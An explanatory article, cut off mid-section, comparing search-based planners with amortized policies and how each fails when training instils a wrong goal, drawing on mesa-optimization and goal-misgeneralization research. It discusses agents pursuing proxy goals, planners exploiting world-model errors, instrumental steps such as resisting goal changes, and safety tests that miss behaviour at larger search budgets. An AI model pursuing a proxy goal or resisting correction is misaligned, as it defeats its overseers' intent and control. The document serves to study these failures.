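# How internal search and amortized policies differ in goal misgeneralization risk and in whether they can be retargeted

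## What search, amortization and goal misgeneralization mean

An artificial agent can choose a good action in two ways. It can search, which means comparing possible actions or plans against a goal when it has to act and taking the best one. Or it can apply a learned function that maps the situation directly to a response, because the work of finding good responses was done during training. This second method is called amortization, after the accounting term for spreading a cost over time. The difference matters for AI safety because training sometimes gives an agent the wrong goal. What such an agent does, and whether anyone can repair it by replacing that goal with a better one, may depend on which method it uses.

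Suppose two programs can each steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The first is a planner with a transition model, which predicts the square each move leads to, and an evaluator, which scores squares and gives the goal square the top score. At every step, the planner traces routes through the maze, picks the shortest one that ends at the goal square, and makes the first move of that route. The second program is a neural network that takes in a picture of the maze and outputs "up", "down", "left" or "right" without tracing any routes. Training has adjusted its weights until its output matches the first move of the shortest route. Both programs solve every training maze in the same number of steps and earn the same reward, so an engineer cannot tell from the training scores alone which one is running.

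### The two mechanisms, formally

Write $s$ for the situation and $a$ for an action. Search computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\,[\,V(s')\,]$$

where $T$ is the transition model, $V$ is the evaluator, and the expectation averages over the outcomes $s'$ that the model allows for. The computation starts afresh for each $s$. In a maze or a board game $a$ stands for a whole sequence of moves, and there are usually too many sequences to examine. Practical planners therefore use a heuristic, a cheap estimate that tells the search which options to examine first.

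Amortization does the optimizing in advance. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the general case as a family of related problems, one for each context, and a model that learns to predict their solutions. For an agent, this means taking many solved cases from some distribution $p$ of training situations and fitting parameters $\phi$ once:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\,[\,\ell(f_\phi(s),\, a^*(s))\,]$$

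Here $\ell$ measures how far the learned response is from the right one. After training, the agent simply outputs $f_\phi(s)$. Without solved cases, training can instead score the responses with the objective itself and adjust $\phi$ to raise the average score. Many policies in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, are trained this way.

Amortization can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In one of Amos's examples, a network solved a batch of 1,024 inference problems for a small image model in 0.4 milliseconds, while a conventional solver needed 8 seconds to reach the same quality. But the network's parameters minimize an average over $p$, so training doesn't directly constrain $f_\phi$ in situations that $p$ leaves out. The formula for search contains no such average, although in practice $T$ and $V$ are often learned functions too, with their own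 weak spots.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) brought the distinction into discussions of AI safety and predicted that the two kinds of system would fail in different ways. In this taxonomy, direct optimization is search. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a new tree of possible moves for each decision. Amortized optimization covers nearly all supervised learning, including language models, as well as model-free reinforcement learning. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would find the best statistical model of the solutions in its training data.

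An algorithm can use an argmax and still be amortized. Q-learning, a common model-free method, trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each action, and the agent then takes the argmax, the action with the highest estimate. Millidge counts Q-learning as amortized because the estimates come directly from a learned function, without any prediction of what the actions lead to. One reader of the post illustrated the difference between search and amortization with two ways to apply the same reward model (a network trained to rate answers) to a language model. Developers can generate many answers to a prompt, score them with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one, which is search over a small set of candidates. They can also use the reward model in reinforcement learning until the language model produces high-scoring answers in one attempt, which is amortization.

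An early version of the post has a slip in its mathematics. The formula concerns variational inference, the branch of statistics from which the term "amortization" comes. There the task is to approximate an intractable distribution $p(z \mid x)$, over the hidden causes $z$ of an observation $x$, by a simpler distribution $q(z; \lambda)$ with adjustable parameters $\lambda$. The post gives the direct solution as the argmax of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity measures how badly $q$ matches its target, so the solution is a minimum:

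$$\lambda^*(x) = \arg\min_{\lambda} \; \mathrm{KL}\,[\,q(z;\lambda) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\,]$$

Amos states the same problem as maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The two versions agree because the ELBO and the divergence sum to $\log p(x)$, which does not depend on $\lambda$, so raising one lowers the other. Millidge's post also has an argmax in the amortized case, where it should be an argmin because the parameters minimize an expected loss over the data set. Readers noticed the error, and it appears to be fixed in the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong.

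Search and amortization are the ends of a range. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never evaluates the objective when it answers, and semi-amortized if it does. A typical semi-amortized model starts from a learned first guess and improves it in $K$ steps, evaluating the objective at each one. When $K$ is zero, the model just returns the learned guess, and as $K$ grows, more of the work happens at run time. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, also belongs in the middle because its tree search uses one learned network that proposes promising moves and another that estimates who is winning. A 2023 commentary on LessWrong, *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, also recommends thinking of a spectrum, and points out that learned functions can prune a search and that a search can generate better data for training the learned function.

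### Search that nobody programmed

The maze network of the second description takes in a picture and outputs a move, but it could still run a search somewhere in its layers. Training could have produced weights that trace and compare routes because doing so is a good way to solve mazes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this possibility mesa-optimization. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and the base optimizer is the training algorithm that produced it, usually gradient descent. In Millidge's vocabulary, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that arose in training, unlike the tree search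 in AlphaGo, which programmers wrote by hand.

The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier, but the classifier generally runs no search itself.

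Why would training produce a search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let $P$ be the total optimizing effort that training can spend, $N$ the number of different situations that each demand their own policy, and $f(x)$ the effort it takes to build a model that does an amount $x$ of searching at run time. Whatever remains after building the search goes into tuning responses, and it has to stretch over all $N$ situations. The effort that reaches any one situation is then

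$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

When $N$ is small, direct tuning works well. For instance, simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and run-time search becomes the better option. A preference for compact programs also favors search, since a short route-finding procedure can replace a long list of turns. A penalty on running time favors stored responses. The model is only a sketch, as its inventors admit, and it gives no estimate of how often real training reaches the point where search is better.

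Internal search mattered for safety because a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches internally, has an objective of its own. This mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, rather than something a programmer wrote down. Once training ends, the model computes its actions from the mesa-objective, and the original reward has no further influence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" bring the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might still navigate skilfully but reliably go to a red object instead of a door. On this account, search makes the failure systematic because the agent works out its behaviour in the new maze from the same wrong objective. In a footnote, the argument's proponents say they assume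 that search gives a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Wrong goals and lost abilities

Suppose the cheese lay in the top right corner of every maze the mouse trained in. The intended goal is "go to the cheese." "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which called for the same behavior in training but can call for different behavior later. We now can't tell from the training scores whether the program searches or which of the two goals it pursues.

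Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training in such a maze gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. Adding a few mazes that do distinguish the goals may not help much. If the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of a hundred, and returns range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average return, and imperfect training may well leave that loss uncorrected. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider two goals that have exactly the same best policies in the training environment, although elsewhere the best policies for one do very badly by the other. They prove that a training method that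 may return any agent with perfect training performance may then return one that pursues the wrong goal under new conditions. The lemma shows that this is possible but not how likely it is. Which goal an agent actually acquires depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm, and on chance.

If the cheese is moved, the mouse is off-distribution, meaning that conditions differ from those in training, and it can fail in two ways. It may run efficiently to the corner where the cheese used to be. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Or it may circle or get stuck against a wall. This is capability failure, in which the agent stops acting competently towards any goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates goal misgeneralization in video-game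 agents and argues that it is potentially more dangerous than capability failure, because an incapable agent causes accidents while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

To tell the two failures apart formally, Langosco and colleagues borrow a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The method compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system saw and did. As a "device", the system follows some fixed mapping $d$ from inputs to outputs. As an "agent", it acts so as to obtain some reward $R$. Each explanation is a weighted mixture over all the candidates of its kind:

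$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each candidate was beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories there. If its reward is low but $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ on average, this indicates a capability failure.

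Langosco and colleagues checked the test in a small grid world, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. They generated trajectories from two clear-cut policies. One walks reliably to where the goal used to be, and the other has memorized one route and acts at random elsewhere. The test gave the first policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent and the second 0.067. For large environments, the sums become intractable, and it is hard to say which goals should count as candidates and how to weight them.

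*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that needs no reward function and applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, by prompting or brief further training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues' earlier definition does not require capability, so the two definitions classify some failures differently. Suppose the new mazes put the cheese behind a type of door that the mouse could open only after long retraining, and the mouse runs to the corner. Under the earlier definition, this would be goal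 misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be a capability failure, because a little tuning would not enable the mouse to reach the cheese.

The definition explicitly does not require the model to represent a goal internally, and neither does the agent and device test, whose only input is the trajectory. If the planner and the network take the same path to the empty corner, the test must return the same probability for both. Orseau and colleagues had already noted this consequence. With tree search switched off, AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive but still plays strong Go, and "it wants to win" is still a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights. An "agent" result is therefore not evidence of search. Accordingly, Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur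 without it.

Hubinger and colleagues' term thus describes what is inside a system, while goal misgeneralization describes what the system does. So a mesa-optimizer may have the intended goal, and an agent that misgeneralizes may contain no search. Does the mechanism change how an agent with a wrong goal fails, for example whether it heads for the same wrong place every time or goes astray in a different way in each new maze? Does the mechanism determine whether anyone can replace the goal without changing the agent's abilities?

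## How a planning agent fails when its learned goal is wrong

Suppose the mouse program that plans learned its transition model and evaluator in training. Because the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, the evaluator may give its top score to the corner instead of the cheese. The proxy goal is then in the evaluator, and the parts that find routes do not depend on it, which is a reason to expect the mouse to navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Whether a real planner behaves like this depends on which of its parts goes wrong.

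A planner makes each decision by proposing candidate plans, predicting where each one leads, scoring the predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the best score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with PlaNet, an agent from 2018. One of PlaNet's three learned models estimates the current state from the agent's observations, another predicts the next state after an action, and the third predicts the reward in each state. At each time step, PlaNet generates many action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards along each, and uses the totals to refine the sequences it generates next.

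### What an error in each step does

If the fault lies in the proposals, the planner never examines the right plan. The mouse may take a long way round or stop in a dead end, even though a route it never considered would have scored better. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, detected this fault by running a known solution through the planner's own transition model and evaluator. In PushT, where a simulated pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a given position, the planner failed on 20 of 64 tasks. On 17 of those, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates. More or better proposals can fix this kind of failure.

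An error in the transition model can instead cause a capability failure. If the model leaves out a wall, the mouse plans a route through the wall, runs into it, plans again from the same square and runs into it again. It reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows a case from Wall, a navigation task where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall.

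If only the evaluator is wrong, the mouse still avoids every wall and takes the shortest route, but it ends at the empty corner from any starting square. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the evaluator deliberately. Their planner scores plans by how far the predicted states lie from a goal state. They reversed the sign of that score, without retraining the transition model, and the agent avoided the goal state instead of approaching it.

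The last step, picking the plan with the highest score, is simple enough that it rarely goes wrong, but it determines which of the other errors affect behavior. The evaluator can badly misjudge a poor plan without changing what the agent does, as long as that plan still scores below the best one. If the evaluator overrates the plan enough to give it the highest score, the agent will choose it.

### Better predictions, worse results

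Ngo and colleagues also conclude from the division between transition model and evaluator that work that would normally improve generalization can be useless or harmful if the evaluator has a bias. Suppose a mouse's transition model misplaces walls in unfamiliar mazes, and its evaluator favors the corner. In a new maze, the mouse mostly bumps into walls and seldom arrives anywhere. Engineers then train the transition model on more mazes, and the collisions stop, but the mouse now reaches the empty corner almost every time. It has fewer capability failures and more goal misgeneralization because it plans more competently towards the same wrong goal.

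This is a thought experiment, and it works only if the evaluator is systematically wrong. If the evaluator favored a different wrong square in each maze, better predictions would take the mouse to those squares more efficiently, but no single goal would explain its behavior. The thought experiment also doesn't show how often training produces a biased evaluator.

Nor does an error in the evaluator always leave the agent looking competent. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, constructed a planner that makes exact predictions, always finds the best short plan, and never moves. Its possible positions lie on the curve $(s, s^2)$, the goal is at $s = 2$, and the evaluator scores a position by its squared straight-line distance from the goal:

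$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

At $s = -1$ the squared distance is 18. Along the route to the goal, it rises above 20 before falling to 0. The planner looks five actions ahead, and each action can increase $s$ by at most 1/8, so every plan that moves forward ends farther from the goal than staying still does. A better transition model could not help, since the predictions are already perfect, although an observer would call this a capability failure.

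The same thing happens outside this constructed example. In four simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues kept the transition model and search procedure fixed but replaced the distant goal with a nearby waypoint from a recorded route, which raised mean success from 9.2% to 59.8%. Evaluator errors are therefore most likely to produce skilful pursuit of a wrong goal when the planner looks far enough ahead to predict how its plans end. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead also needs an evaluator that correctly rates the positions along the way.

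### Searching harder with a flawed evaluator

If the evaluator and the predictions were perfect, considering more plans could never do harm, because the planner could always keep the best plan it had found so far. A flawed evaluator removes this guarantee. Suppose a delivery company cares about safety as well as punctuality, but its planner scores plans only by the number of parcels that arrive on time. Plan A uses ordinary routes, Plan B skips the vehicle checks, and Plan C sends the vans through a pedestrian zone.

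| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 4 |
| C | 20 | −30 |

A planner that considers only A chooses A and does well. If it also considers B, it chooses B, and the true value drops to 4. If it considers all three, it chooses C, the worst option. Its score has risen from 10 to 20, so anyone who monitors only the score will see steady improvement.

Yet a flawed score need not make search harmful. Let the true value $V$ of a plan follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the evaluator report the proxy score $P = V + E$, where the error $E$ is also normal, has mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and is independent of $V$. The covariance of $V$ and $P$ is 1 and the variance of $P$ is $1 + s^2$, so the expected true value of a plan with score $P$ is

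$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}\,P = \frac{P}{1+s^2}$$

The true value is lower on average than a high score suggests, but it still rises with the score. When $s = 1$, the true value averages half the score, and the highest-scoring plan out of 10 has an expected true value of about 1.09. This rises to 1.77 with 100 plans and 2.29 with 1,000. When $s = 3$, the true value averages only a tenth of the score, and the three figures are 0.49, 0.79 and 1.03. Search is much less useful in this case, but choosing the plan with the highest $P$ from a larger set still raises the expected $V$.

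The two examples differ in how the error relates to the true value among the plans with the highest scores. The delivery planner overrates A by 0, B by 10 and C by 50, so the worse a plan is, the more it overrates it. In the Gaussian example the error has no connection to the plan's quality. If we let $V$ and $E$ have a correlation $\rho$, the factor in front of $P$ becomes

$$\frac{1+\rho s}{1+2\rho s+s^2}$$

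This is negative when $\rho s < -1$, and selecting harder on the score then lowers the true value. This requires errors that vary more than the true values and tend to be higher for worse plans. The tails of the distributions also matter. If $E$ is independent of $V$ but has much heavier tails, the top-scoring plan among very many wins mainly because of an enormous error. Its expected true value then falls back towards 0, the expected value of a plan picked at random.

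There are two reasons to doubt that a learned evaluator's errors are independent of a plan's quality. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned two goals, to make money and to be honest. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, it will count some very profitable strategies as honest that humans would not. A wide search for profit is likely to find them because dishonesty is profitable. The second reason is statistical, since training fits the evaluator to ordinary plans and a long search finds unusual ones.

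Tian and colleagues measured how search changes the reliability of a score, although the errors in their experiments came from the transition models. These learned models, called world models, predict compressed features of future images. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats. On the Wall task, the resulting plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

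The researchers also executed samples of the candidates to compare predicted with true costs. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44% did. In the Gaussian formula, these shares correspond to an $s$ of about 0.4 and 1.1. With a fixed $s$, the formula predicts that more search brings further gains. The fall in success suggests that $s$ is not fixed, and that the search moved towards plans on which the model was less accurate.

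Jia and colleagues give a bound for the simpler case in which the set of $N$ candidates is fixed and the errors are independent, with a spread of at most $\sigma$. On average, the chosen plan is then at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ worse than the best candidate. This guarantees a nearly optimal choice when $\sigma$ is small, so adding candidates helps, but it guarantees little when $\sigma$ is large. The search then often picks the most overrated plan, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. The experimental results were consistent with this. With one of the world models, quadrupling the number of candidates raised success on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks with larger prediction errors, success went from 45 to 43 of 112.

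### Steps that training never rewarded

A planning agent can choose a step it has never taken or been rewarded for, merely because its transition model predicts that the step will help bring about a high-scoring outcome. Suppose the training mazes had no vases, but a new maze has a glass vase in the shortest corridor. If the transition model correctly predicts that the vase will break and let the mouse through, the mouse runs through it, because the evaluator scores only squares. The mouse could break the vase even if the evaluator correctly favored the cheese's square. If the evaluator favors the corner instead, the mouse breaks the vase and also fails to reach the cheese.

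Some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. Ngo and colleagues list acquiring resources, persuading other agents, and preventing others from changing the agent's goals. A robot that only has to fetch coffee needs to stay switched on until it has fetched it, whatever its training rewarded. Its reason to avoid being switched off lasts only a few minutes, but if a goal extends over years or over the whole world, the reason lasts as long and reaches as far as the goal does. A planner will find these steps only if its search looks far enough ahead and its transition model is accurate about actions it has rarely or never seen.

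The same mechanism makes a planner's behavior depend on its computing time. Engineers can change the number of candidates and the length of the plans after training, without changing any weights. With a short time limit, the delivery planner might consider only plan A and pass every safety test. On faster hardware, it would get as far as plan C. The tests would accurately show how the planner behaves with the amount of search they allowed, but not with more. A purely amortized policy lacks these settings, because it computes the same function however much time is available.

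### Do planners keep their abilities in new conditions?

So far we have assumed that the planner with the wrong goal has a transition model that still works in the new environment. But a learned transition model can fail off-distribution too, like the evaluator. Much of the older evidence concerns MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own transition model. Like AlphaGo, it guides its tree search with a policy network that suggests actions and a value network that evaluates positions.

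Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched MuZero's search on and off in different roles across eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and full MuZero got 100. Without search at test time, the median score was 46.7 for an agent that looked only one step ahead in training and 90.3 for one that trained with full search. So search helped mostly by producing better training data and learning targets.

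In another experiment, the full program outperformed agents without test-time search by 7.4 percentage points. Adding more search did not generally help. At 625 simulated lines of play per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline. When the researchers replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, extra search gained only about 2 points over the baseline.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and tested them in mazes they had not seen. With the learned model, search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to prediction errors that build up over long sequences. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and performance began to decline only at 3,125 simulations.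 But performance levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

Perfect predictions did not prevent failure, because the search still relied on the value network to judge positions where it stopped looking ahead. Even with the exact simulator, performance collapsed under breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of following the policy network's suggestions. This search reached positions that the trained agent would rarely enter, where the value network's estimates were poor. In these tests, the value network's errors made the agent incompetent rather than skilled at pursuing some other goal.

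In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the limits of the transition model itself. They trained agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. From many positions, they tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions and compared the predicted reward with the true one. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. They then removed the policy network's guidance from the search. Without it, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy network had been keeping the search close to familiar actions, for which the model's predictions were more accurate. This evidence suggests that MuZero was unlikely to find an entirely new route to a wrong goal.

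However, *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models*, another study of MuZero, identifies planning as one of three factors that help it generalize to new versions of an environment. Sobal and colleagues provide stronger evidence that planners keep their abilities in new environments. They trained one planner and five model-free methods on recorded movements through a few maze layouts and tested them on other layouts. Only the planner solved the new mazes. In a familiar two-room environment with plenty of good data, the planner did worst, succeeding 79.6% of the time while the other methods succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. When the data contained no trips through the door between the rooms, the planner's success rate fell to 34.4%. Four of the model-free methods did worse, but one still reached 100%. Planning seems to help most when the layout changes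 but the local effects of actions, which the transition model has learned, stay the same.

Ordinary tests can miss such limits. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, point out that standard benchmarks often stay close to the training conditions, so a world model may do well on them and still model its environment incorrectly. Their test environments therefore let researchers vary features such as color, size and friction. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that planning at the moment of decision improves performance outside the training tasks, but also describes a characteristic failure in planners that generate intermediate states to aim for. Most of these planners accept targets that are impossible to reach, and they often behave erratically as a result. Adding a learned check that rejects impossible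 targets improved performance considerably.

Search can take a planner off-distribution even if the environment does not change. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains why. A world model typically learns from expert behavior, but the planner selects actions only for their predicted results, whether or not they resemble that behavior. The optimization therefore tends to find inputs on which the model makes large errors. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner for this effect. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. The poor results on the Wall task were partly due to faulty training data, in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. After the researchers retrained the model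 on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%.

Jia and colleagues separated the transition model from the evaluator more directly. On Metaworld, they applied the planner's cost function to both predicted and actual outcomes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cost function scored 0.94 at distinguishing success from failure with the actual outcomes and 0.54 with the predicted ones. The evaluator was sound, but the transition model gave it poor predictions. They then kept the PushT task, the evaluator and the search fixed while reducing the numerical precision of the transition model's weights. With one world model, a planner that started its search from recorded demonstrations solved 86 of 96 episodes at full precision, 44 at 5 bits and none at 3 bits.

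Several repairs keep the search where the predictions are reliable. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples candidates around an existing policy's actions, which reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states and penalized plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Neither repair changes the evaluator's goal. Ngo and colleagues' argument implies that these repairs would make a planner with a wrong goal reach that goal more often.

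## How an amortized policy fails outside its training conditions

A purely amortized mouse has only weights that produced good moves in the training mazes, with no evaluator that could encode the goal "go to the corner". If the cheese appears somewhere else, the mouse's behavior depends on how those weights generalize. Millidge argued that this dependence probably makes amortized agents safer than planners.

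### The case for amortized agents

A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time to find moves that nobody has ever played. An amortized chess player has to learn from millions of games, and its play in a new position depends entirely on how its network generalizes. Neural networks do not generalize accurately to situations far from their training data. A planner's behavior can therefore move arbitrarily far from its past behavior as its search grows, while an amortized agent should mostly do things similar to what it has done before. For example, an amortized delivery agent would be unlikely to send vans through a pedestrian zone unless something similar had appeared in its training.

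Unlike a planner, an amortized agent uses extra computing power to fit its training data more closely. If harmful responses are rare in the data, a closer fit should make them rare in the agent's behavior too. The main remaining danger is misgeneralization, where the agent gives harmful responses more probability than the data justify. Millidge expects this danger to change gradually, because the error of generative models falls along smooth power laws as developers add data and computing power. If the error falls with the 0.1 power of computing, for instance, ten times as much computing removes only about a fifth of it. Sudden jumps in ability would then be unlikely, and engineers could, at least in theory, work out how an agent will behave in new conditions before they deploy it. They could also control an amortized agent through its choice of training data as well as its reward function,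 whereas they can control a very powerful planner only through its reward function.

Readers of Millidge's post questioned whether scaling laws apply under new conditions. The laws describe errors on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the ways later conditions might differ. Another objection is that in reinforcement learning the agent gathers its own data, so extra computing power produces more experience, which may include harmful actions that happened to earn reward. Removing those actions from the data could be as hard as removing bad plans from a search. Millidge concedes that training may produce a search inside a network that looks amortized, in which case the argument would overstate the network's safety.

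### Stored responses in a changed maze

If a policy consists of stored responses, it should fail in predictable ways. Suppose a new wall blocks a corridor that was open in every training maze. The picture still resembles training pictures in which the correct move was "right", so the network outputs "right" and the mouse hits the wall. The picture has not changed, so the network outputs "right" again. A policy that has no memory and always gives the same response to the same picture can never leave this loop. If the policy instead samples its moves from learned probabilities, the mouse will get out eventually, but only by chance. A planner whose transition model includes the new wall computes another route.

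Stored responses also have to combine into a working route, with each move continuing the one before it, and an amortized policy never checks that they do. Suppose 95% of the mouse's moves in a new maze are correct and its errors are independent. It would complete a 20-step route without an error 36% of the time, and a 60-step route only 5% of the time. Each error may also take it to squares that good routes rarely visit, where its next moves are likely to be worse. Since the errors point in different directions, the mouse has no single wrong destination. If this reasoning is right, amortized agents should mostly suffer capability failures, and goal misgeneralization should be rare.

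Shah and colleagues describe an agent that showed both capability failure and goal misgeneralization with the same weights, depending on what changed after training. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world, where an expert bot demonstrated the order. When its view was upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure, as the reasoning above would predict. Goal misgeneralization occurred when the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although its observations included the penalties.

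### Video-game agents that kept their skills

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained are a good test of the prediction because they had no built-in planner. They learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free method, on about 100,000 generated levels of each game. Their networks were feedforward, so information passed through the layers once, from the picture to the action. The agents saw one frame at a time and had no recurrent memory, so they could not remember their last move.

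In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Training runs with other random seeds gave the same result.

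An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often a policy would touch an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests that the coin still influenced them slightly. They separately counted capability failures, the runs in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

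When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often, and higher percentages helped further. The share needed varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained similar feedforward networks with PPO on three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal called for different behavior. In two of the tasks, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

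These results support Millidge's claim that the data matter as much as the reward, since the reward function was correct throughout. An experiment by Shah and colleagues also supports this claim. Their agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples.

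Engineers may not know which situations separate the two goals, but training methods can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favor levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so training uses them more often. The most advanced method also made small edits to levels and used the true best possible score for each one. It prevented goal misgeneralization in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it used estimates of the best scores instead, it did worse than ordinary training on the most complex task.

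Langosco and colleagues also ran two maze experiments. In one, they trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese appeared elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to find the cheese elsewhere in the maze, but agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

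The other maze experiment removed location as a cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, and then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched in color, in 89% of 102 trials. This figure excludes mazes where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner, which is a capability failure.

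In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and gets a reward for every chest it opens. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen, which only shows the keys it already has. A planner with an accurate transition model would predict that the agent can't pick these up, so this behavior looks more like a learned response to anything that resembles a key.

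### The actor and the critic

A PPO network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic guides the actor's training but has no part in choosing moves afterwards. Because it scores situations, as a planner's evaluator does, we might expect it to contain the agent's goal.

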